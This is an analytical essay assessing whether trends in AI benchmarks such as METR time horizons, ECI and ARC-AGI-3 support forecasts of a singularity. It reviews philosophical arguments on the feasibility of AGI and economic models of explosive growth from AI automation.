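Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, measures progress on a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each system. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, however, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164.

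Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, found a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A constant number of points a year is linear growth, yet METR's chart, which covers many of the same systems, shows exponential growth.

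The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the systems METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. A gain of 14 points a year is therefore 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figures. So the two charts show much the same progress. It looks linear on the ECI chart and exponential on METR's because ECI points behave like the logarithm of task length.

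METR calculates the time horizon as 2^(α/β), so if the ability α rises by the same amount every year and β stays fixed, the horizon grows exponentially. The same test results would then form a straight line when plotted as α and an increasingly steep curve when plotted as the horizon.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that nobody has a scale on which each additional unit always means the same amount of extra capability. Walsh makes a similar complaint about measures of intelligence. Hours of human work have a practical meaning that index points lack, because employers pay for hours. But a system that completes tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as valuable or intelligent, so the trend argument can't assume that exponential growth in task length is exponential growth in intelligence.

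### The AI 2027 curve

One well-known forecast used a horizon curve that does reach infinity. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a model in which the horizon might grow faster than exponentially. In that version, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes time T, all the doublings still to come take

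T(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The forecasters chose this shape because someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so going from one year to two may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. A system with only finite ability would also have an infinite horizon if it matched people on tasks of every length. An infinity in this curve would therefore mean that AI had caught up with people on this kind of task, which would not by itself mean an intelligence explosion.

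In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique. One of titotal's main complaints was that the forecast date hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.5 months and the target is a horizon of 20,000 hours, or ten working years. The accelerating curve reaches the target in 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in 42 months from one second. Making the starting horizon 900 times shorter therefore delays the date by only five months, whereas with a constant doubling time it would delay it by 44. A forecaster who chooses the accelerating curve has largely fixed the date by that choice. Lifland, replying for the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's criticisms but still expected growth to accelerate.

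The data don't settle the disagreement. METR compared curves on results from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. But the doubling time has since fallen by about as much as the 10 per cent rule implies. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, which under that rule should cut the doubling time from seven months to three. A single speed-up around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth, would explain the figures equally well. If the acceleration were continuous, the doubling time should have kept shrinking in 2026. METR's estimate instead rose from 89 days in January to roughly 110 in November, although the tasks had changed in between.

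Results since mid-2025 have counted against both the accelerating curve and its doubters. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared GPT-5 with the curve, which predicted an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes, and the commenter could not see how any system would close the gap in time. None did by December, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. By late 2026 the gap had reopened, with the curve predicting tasks that take people months and METR's latest tests putting the best systems at about a week.

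Kokotajlo nevertheless said in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 "after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) traces the renewed alarm mainly to a METR report that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI itself. This claim about feedback does not depend on the shape of the horizon curve.

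### A forecast of levelling off

Guangyin Jin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*. They modelled AI development as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of technology:

A = K₁/(1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂/(1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂))) + …

Each wave has its own ceiling K, speed r and midpoint (t₁, t₂ and so on), when it grows fastest. The researchers fitted the model to historical statistics on AI and checked it against data such as counts of AI papers. They found that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and would decline around 2035 to 2040 unless someone made a fundamental innovation. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

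Measures of capability show no peak in 2024. METR's horizon has doubled faster since then than it did before, and the ECI has kept rising by at least 14 points a year. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because the number of papers can peak while the systems keep improving, and nobody can check the later dates yet. But the forecast gives little reason to expect an early slowdown in capability, because a curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. The forecast also makes an exception for fundamental innovations, which could start another wave at any time, and Kurzweil's theory predicts a succession of such waves.

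### From a score to a singularity

Predicting a singularity from METR's chart requires three inferences, each of which needs its own evidence: that the scores predict performance in real work, that success in this work will spread to nearly all intellectual work, and that AI this broad would cause a break in history.

ECI scores overstate performance in real work, at least for now. Naam used records that OpenAI and Google have released of how their staff use AI. He estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the systems handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets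 for its employees, even though two had the highest ECI scores of any model.

Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field well may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours long could take one hour for the researcher who would normally do it. METR also chooses self-contained tasks that a program can score, while real tasks often have vague goals and depend on other people.

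Rapid growth would soon close even a large gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. It therefore matters whether performance in real work is improving as quickly as the scores. Naam says it isn't, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks are more encouraging. iXBT reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 per cent by the autumn. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13 to 35 per cent. Their autumn success rate on the longer tasks was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long, so the length of task they can complete 23 per cent of the time has at least doubled in about seven months. This comparison is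 rough too, because staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. It suggests that the agents are getting better at real work quickly, but it doesn't show that they are improving as fast as they are on the benchmarks.

Even excellent performance on these tasks would not amount to advanced AI, which has to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of a hundred or more. A system could therefore complete programming tasks that take people a month but fail at tasks in another job that take them an hour.

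AI seems particularly weak at judgement. For the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is easy for code but hard for a choice of research direction. If companies find a way to train judgement as effectively as programming, the trend in software may be a good guide to other work. If they don't, the horizon on METR's tasks could keep doubling for years while AI still fell short in much of what managers, lawyers and scientists do.

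The chart provides the least evidence about what would happen after advanced AI is developed. METR measures AI against people, so the highest result it could record is that AI systems succeed at every task a person can complete. The horizon would then be infinite and the measurements would end, whether those systems went on to design far better ones or never improved again.

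## The first premise: advanced AI can and will be built

The first premise of the feasibility argument is that people can and will build AI that does nearly all intellectual work. That is much broader than the programming tasks on which METR's chart tracks AI performance. Writers often shorten the premise to "advanced AI is feasible", but "feasible" covers three claims of very different strength.

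### Possible, affordable, and built by a date

The weakest claim is that advanced AI is possible in principle, meaning that no law of logic or physics rules it out. A stronger claim is that people can design and build it at a cost they would accept, and a still stronger one is that they will have done so by a stated time. Nuclear fusion shows that the first kind of claim can be true without establishing the others. The Sun releases energy by fusion, and physicists have tried to build power stations on the same principle since the 1950s. None sells electricity yet, and for decades forecasts of when one would do so have been wrong.

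| Conclusion | What it requires of the first premise |
|---|---|
| AI will matter | Nothing, since existing systems already affect how people work |
| AI will transform society | People can build advanced AI at an acceptable cost, and at some point they do |
| AI will set off runaway self-improvement | Usually the same, plus a reason to expect each improvement to lead to more |
| Any of these will happen by a given date | People build the necessary systems early enough for the effects to follow by then |

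The word "usually" allows for Chalmers's point that a system well below the human level overall could start a runaway process if it were good enough at designing AI. Possibility in principle is not enough for any of the last three conclusions, but disproving it would be enough to defeat the feasibility argument.

### The brain as an existence proof

The usual argument for possibility starts from the brain:

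1. Human brains do intellectual work.
2. A brain is a physical system and works by physical processes.
3. If one physical system can do this work, people could in principle make another that does it.

Someone could reject the second premise by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for this stronger claim. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. The third premise is hard to reject because it leaves open what the other system is made of. Even if the system had to be made of living tissue, a brain grown in a laboratory would count.

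The argument is strong, but like the Sun it shows only that the thing is possible. Chalmers tries to get from possibility to prediction with an emulation argument that has three premises: the brain is a machine, we will have the capacity to emulate it before long (within centuries), and an emulation would be AI. By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is close enough to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters", which are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

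The clause about defeaters makes the conclusion easier to defend without making it trivial. If people never managed to emulate a brain because the task was too complicated for them, Chalmers's second premise would be false, and he could not call the difficulty a defeater.

That premise is also the least certain of the three. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't record how each connection changes with experience. Emulating a human brain seems plausible within centuries, but nobody has good grounds for promising it within decades. An emulation would also have the abilities of only one person. Chalmers uses "AI" for any system as intelligent as an average human, but advanced AI has to do nearly all intellectual work, so building it this way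 would require emulating many people from different professions.

His other argument appeals to evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck. We can't tell how much from our own existence, because any observers must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on a trillion others. Evolution also had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so the argument relies on human designers finding shortcuts. Their record is mixed, since engineers built aeroplanes that flew faster than birds within about a decade of the first powered flight, but still can't build a machine that repairs itself and reproduces as a sparrow does.

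### What current systems can do

In 2010, Chalmers thought that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. Progress since then has provided a more direct argument for the premise. AI systems already do many kinds of intellectual work that recently seemed out of reach, and supporters say the remaining kinds do not require anything fundamentally different. This claim about the remaining kinds is the doubtful part of the argument, so the most relevant evidence comes from testing AI systems on unfamiliar and very hard problems.

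ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, in March 2026. The test puts an AI system into simple video games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI system scored 0.37 per cent. A revision in April put the best score at 0.5 per cent.

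| 2026 | AI system | Score in ARC Prize's standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best system at release | 0.5 per cent (revised) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 per cent |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 per cent |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 per cent |

These are not percentages of games solved. The score on each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes ten times as many actions as that player therefore scores 1 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent is what a system would get if it finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human, or if it matched the human on most levels and failed the others. The formula gives slow solutions almost no credit, so the rise since March overstates the growth in ability.

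OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both figures, which come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. It also cost less to run, $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the second harness the model scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, so better memory seems to account for much of the gap. Only the 62.7 per cent is comparable with the earlier scores. But 99.9 per cent may be the better guide to what people can build, because nobody would choose a worse memory for a system meant for real work. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings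 like these if they weren't developed for the test and every customer can use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Practice may explain some of the improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

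Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025, the best systems solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent in September 2026, on a version that Epoch had corrected in between. But each problem has an answer that its writer already knew and that a computer can check. The test doesn't measure the ability to decide which questions are worth asking, which mathematicians also need.

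AI systems have also proved results that nobody had proved before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discount earlier AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They say that some of these problems were obscure rather than deep, and that the systems mainly recombined existing techniques. The first objection doesn't apply to the cycle double cover conjecture, which is famous among specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recombined existing techniques to solve it, but human mathematicians also achieve a lot that way.

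If these results hold up, it is hard to argue that AI can't deal with novelty or difficult reasoning at all. They are much weaker evidence that AI can do the rest of intellectual work, where goals are vague and no program can check the answer.

### Objections from logic and from the body

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a human mind. Kurt Gödel had proved that every consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas reasoned that a person can find such a statement for any machine and see that it is true, which the machine can't do. But the person must know that the machine's system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a program complicated enough to have human abilities. Even if Lucas were right, his argument wouldn't rule out machines that do most human work, because jobs such as law and engineering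 don't depend on seeing that Gödel's unprovable statements are true.

The physicist Roger Penrose also drew on Gödel, but his argument applies only to computers, whereas Lucas's applied to all machines. He thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he allows that it is still a mechanical system. As Chalmers points out, people might then build machines that use the same processes.

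Hubert Dreyfus objected to the way most AI researchers programmed computers in the 1970s, which was to write explicit rules for handling symbols. He argued that people don't think that way. He allowed that the brain might work by processes below the level of symbols, such as those in neural networks, which today's leading AI systems use. He also held that human skill depends on having a body. If that is true of intellectual work in general, engineers will have to give AI sensors and limbs, or a simulated world to practise in. That would make advanced AI more expensive but still possible.

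John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside because he measures intelligence by behaviour. The feasibility argument can do the same, because machines that did the work of scientists would affect the world in much the same way whether or not they understood what they were doing.

### Whether anyone could obtain a model of the mind

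Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, agree that the mind is entirely physical but claim that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment.

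Their formal argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average along one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth either rises by 50 per cent or falls by 40 per cent, with equal probability. The average wealth over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together leave him with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had, so he loses about 5 per cent a round. Someone who knew only the average would wrongly expect his wealth to grow.

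Machine learning, they say, relies on the cases a system meets in use having the same distribution as those it was trained on. Human life keeps producing new kinds of cases, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

They are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can perform well without one. People also learn from a limited past and then face situations nothing prepared them for. Landgrebe and Smith agree that human brains handle these well, and even define intelligence as the ability to do so. Brains acquired this ability from evolution and experience, without anyone supplying a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a reason why no artificial system could acquire it in a similar way. The world's unpredictability can't be that reason, because brains face it too.

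They have a better answer to the emulation argument, which is that nobody can measure enough to simulate a brain from the laws of physics. The simulation would need the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. But Chalmers asks only that an emulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. People keep their skills overnight although countless particles in their brains have moved, so an emulation presumably doesn't have to track every particle. Nobody knows how much detail it would need.

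Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could in principle simulate a brain if someone had the right model. When they call artificial general intelligence impossible, they mean that no one could ever build it. They also distrust benchmarks, citing an audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined from a popular programming test. They concede that bad tests don't prove machines incapable, but predict that AI will fail on constantly renewed problems absent from its training. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official ARC-AGI-3 scores private, so its test is fairly close to what they describe. The rise to 62.7 per cent in six months counts against their prediction, though training on similar games makes it less than decisive.

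### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the computing time it requires grows so steeply with its size that even moderately large cases can't be solved in practice.

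Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their theorem and disputes it. A learner receives examples of situations and of what people did in them, drawn from a distribution D. It has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset appropriate in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as the problem size n grows, though not too quickly. According to the theorem, no efficient method can reliably find such a program. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, learning could not efficiently produce AI that was even slightly better than chance at acting like a person.

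Guerzhoy found that D stands for human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour can't be learned. By the same reasoning, no machine could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

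Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and a learning method that suits such regularities may succeed where an all-purpose method would fail. *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates the gap between the worst case and the cases people care about with the problem of finding the shortest route through many cities. As far as anyone knows, this problem is intractable in general, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

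Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, that machines can learn human behaviour. Someone might still repair the proof, but they would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically. Even a repaired proof would rule out only learning from examples of behaviour, not brain emulation.

### Doubts about language models

The best-known sceptics within AI research mostly doubt the current method. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks large language models, the systems underlying today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly from text, and he favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models approximate the products of intelligence but lack judgement. In one study they cite, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts,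 but when the evidence was thin, the people tended to be cautious while the models still gave confident ratings. Melanie Mitchell asks in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at primary-school problems.

If these critics are right, progress will stall until somebody finds a better approach. Many forecasts of dates would then be wrong, but advanced AI would be no less possible. LeCun presumably agrees, since he is working on an alternative. The systems they criticise have also changed, as companies now add reinforcement learning, memory and software tools to their language models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues listed long tasks among the weaknesses of current systems. METR's time horizons suggest rapid improvement on such tasks, at least in software, but there is less sign of improvement in judgement.

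### Whether human-level AI already exists

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in February 2026 that current language models are already artificial general intelligence (AGI) by any reasonable standard. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, they want to judge AI as we judge people, whom we don't expect to be free of error or to master every subject. They divide the evidence into levels, the first of which is adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The next level is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and Chen's group thinks the best models have reached this too. The highest level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve.

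Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar environments, and that Chen's group has lowered the standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the group moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Readers of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* raised further objections. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen's group defines AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, but excuses AI from those that require a body. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table, with a good reply to everything anyone might type, would pass any typed test without being at all intelligent.

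Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence", but the feasibility argument doesn't depend on that meaning because its first premise is about work. Maudlin's table would satisfy the premise if anyone could build it, but he accepts that it might have to be larger than the visible universe. The standard that Chen's group uses is too low for this argument, because a system could be as generally intelligent as an individual person, in their sense, and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Anyone who adopted their definition could call the first premise true today. But the second premise would then be much harder to defend, because it would mean that AI no better than the models of early 2026 will bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

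### Where the trends come in

None of the arguments that advanced AI is possible relies on a growth curve, but trends matter for its cost and timing. Suppose that emulating a brain takes a thousand times as much computing as anyone can afford. Emulation will become affordable in about 20 years if the price of computing halves every two years, and in about 40 if the price halves every four. If the price stops falling, emulation will remain possible in principle but unaffordable.

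Chalmers considered hardware trends a poor guide to the date of human-level AI because he thought the main obstacle was software. But cheaper computing has since helped to produce better software. Neural networks improved greatly once companies could afford to train much larger ones on much more data.

Test scores are more direct evidence, and people can sometimes extrapolate them successfully over short periods. In July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that AI systems would saturate the test by the end of the year if the line on the chart continued. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other harness. But this forecast covered one test over a few months, and nobody has a comparable curve for intellectual work as a whole.

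### A deliberate halt

People might also be able to build advanced AI but decide not to. Chalmers calls this a motivational defeater, and he thinks this kind of defeater is the most likely. Human cloning is a precedent. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and later cloned monkeys by the same method, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, and few people have much to gain from it.

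Far more people would gain from advanced AI, so a halt would be harder to maintain. Like Vinge, Chalmers doubts that a ban would work indefinitely, even one backed by financial or military measures. Cheaper computing would add to the difficulty, because governments would have to watch more groups than the few companies that can now afford to train the leading systems. A pause of several years could falsify a forecast for 2030, but a halt would falsify the undated premise only if it held in every country for as long as people remained able to build the machines.

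## The second premise: the arrival of advanced AI would bring large change

If no halt holds and somebody builds advanced AI, the feasibility argument still needs its second premise, that the arrival of such AI would bring large change. Forecasts by economists and AI researchers range from an extra 0.06 percentage points of growth a year to a world economy that grows by 30 per cent a year or more. Much of this spread comes from different assumptions about how much of the world's work AI will be able to do.

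### How large is large

| Size of change | What it would mean | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A useful technology | Productivity grows faster by up to a percentage point or two a year, for a decade or so | Computers and the internet in the 1990s |
| An Industrial Revolution | Incomes multiply and most people's work changes | American income per person since 1820 |
| Explosive growth | World output grows by 30 per cent a year, ten times today's rate | None |

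In this premise, "large change" means change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution, which was huge in total but slow from year to year. At 1.7 per cent a year, the American average since 1820, income per person becomes 29 times as high in two centuries. Growth of only 3.4 per cent a year would produce the same increase in one century, and growth of 30 per cent would produce it in 13 years. AI could therefore change the world as much as steam power and electricity did without explosive growth.

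Kurzweil's definition of the singularity is loose enough that the Industrial Revolution meets it, so anyone who accepts the second premise probably accepts a singularity in his sense, though not in Good's or Vinge's.

Output is also an incomplete measure of change. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Acemoglu, an economist who expects little growth from AI, says that revolutions have followed wherever 30 or 40 per cent of new graduates could not find jobs. AI might cause that kind of upheaval while adding little to output.

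### Labour that people can copy

A profitable company can buy more machines, but a country can't use this year's output to double its skilled workforce by next year. Raising and educating a worker takes about two decades, and richer families tend to have fewer children. Labour has therefore grown slowly even when the rest of the economy grew fast.

AI that can do a worker's job would remove this limit, because developers could train a system once and then run copies of it on as many machines as they can afford. They could also copy only the best system. Running a system ten times as fast takes roughly ten times as much computing power, so speed wouldn't make the work cheaper, but it could let a ten-year project finish in one year.

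AI could bring large change without superhuman intelligence, as a commenter on the physicist Michael Nielsen's blog post *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* pointed out, citing Robin Hanson, the economist who fitted growth modes to history. In a 2001 paper, Hanson added machine intelligence to a standard growth model. In the model, machines are expensive at first and do only the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage, but they take over most jobs as computing gets cheaper. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before the change. Afterwards, its growth rate is of the same order as the rate at which computing improves, which Hanson put at 40 per cent a year.

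Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* applies the idea to emulated human brains. In its scenario, employers copy the most productive people in vast numbers, competition pushes wages down toward the cost of running a copy, and the economy doubles perhaps every month. The emulations are no cleverer than the people they came from, but the argument requires them to be cheap, and nobody yet knows how to make one.

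### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is the most thorough review of these ideas. It defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 per cent, and offers three arguments that AI able to replace human workers would produce it.

One argument concerns returns to scale. Suppose that an economy doubles its workers and machines. With the same technology, it should produce twice as much. It can also double its research, which improves the technology. Discoveries get harder, but on the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use, doubling research still raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold. If people can build workers as well as machines, they can reinvest this output in more of both, and each round of growth is faster than the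 last. Roodman found this feedback in his models. Growth would still accelerate if doubling workers and machines less than doubled output, as long as it raised output by more than 60 per cent (a factor of 2^0.68).

Another argument does without new discoveries. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of the computing for one digital worker and s is the share of output that people invest. They take 10¹⁵ calculations per second as their best guess for the brain. At 2023 prices, that much computing cost about $15,000, and the condition holds if people invest at least 20 per cent of output, as many countries have done. The result depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. At 10¹⁶ calculations per second, explosive growth looked unlikely at those prices, and Kurzweil's own estimate was 2 × 10¹⁶. However,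 the price of the hardware was halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a factor of ten in a little over eight.

The formula also leaves out robots, and a rush to buy chips would raise chip prices. In 2023, all the world's computers could have run at most about 100 million such AI workers, fewer than the American labour force.

Their last argument is that AI could cause a single large jump in output. If AI took over 90 per cent of tasks and made them almost free, and people could switch to the remaining tasks, output might rise a hundredfold. That would mean growth of 58 per cent a year if the rise took ten years, but only 6 per cent if it took 80. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because nobody knows how long such a change would take.

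They then assess nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. "Unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 per cent, and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 per cent.

| Objection | Verdict | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | England banned exports of its new machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s, and smugglers took it abroad anyway |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Towns and cities cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land |
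| Automation is slow | Unlikely | The last tasks to go are worth the most, so growth comes in a rush at the end |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | Unlikely | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Statistical agencies would adapt to such a big change |
| Discoveries become too hard | Very unlikely | Enough digital workers could produce the growth without them |
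| People prefer human service | Very unlikely | This probably protects only 5 to 10 per cent of tasks |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them let people make more workers |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The limits are far away |

They conclude that if AI can do nearly all tasks, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", meaning a probability of 33 to 66 per cent. They consider any estimate under 20 per cent unreasonably low. Davidson had earlier suggested 30 per cent under a similar condition.

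Each of the nine objections looks weak, but the chance that at least one succeeds could be large. If we give the five "unlikely" objections a 20 per cent chance each and the four "very unlikely" ones 5 per cent each, and treat them as independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 27 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they think the objections would succeed or fail together. For example, if AI workers proved very good at solving problems, they could get round several obstacles at once. That is reasonable, but there is no data on how the obstacles are related, so the headline odds depend on a judgement.

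### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The main counter-argument is that the work AI can't do will hold back the rest. Suppose that AI does a share a of some job and does it s times as fast as people, who still do the remainder at their old speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does 80 per cent of the job 100 times as fast, its part takes 0.8 per cent of the original time, while the remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 20.8 per cent of the original time, so it goes about 4.8 times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent of the job, the whole job goes about 50 times as fast.

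| Share AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Faster AI makes almost no difference in the upper rows. Once AI does half the job ten times as fast, making it even faster can raise the gain by only about a tenth. At the bottom of the table, automating the last 1 per cent of the work doubles the gain, from 50 to 100. If the AI takes no time at all, automating that 1 per cent removes the limit on the gain.

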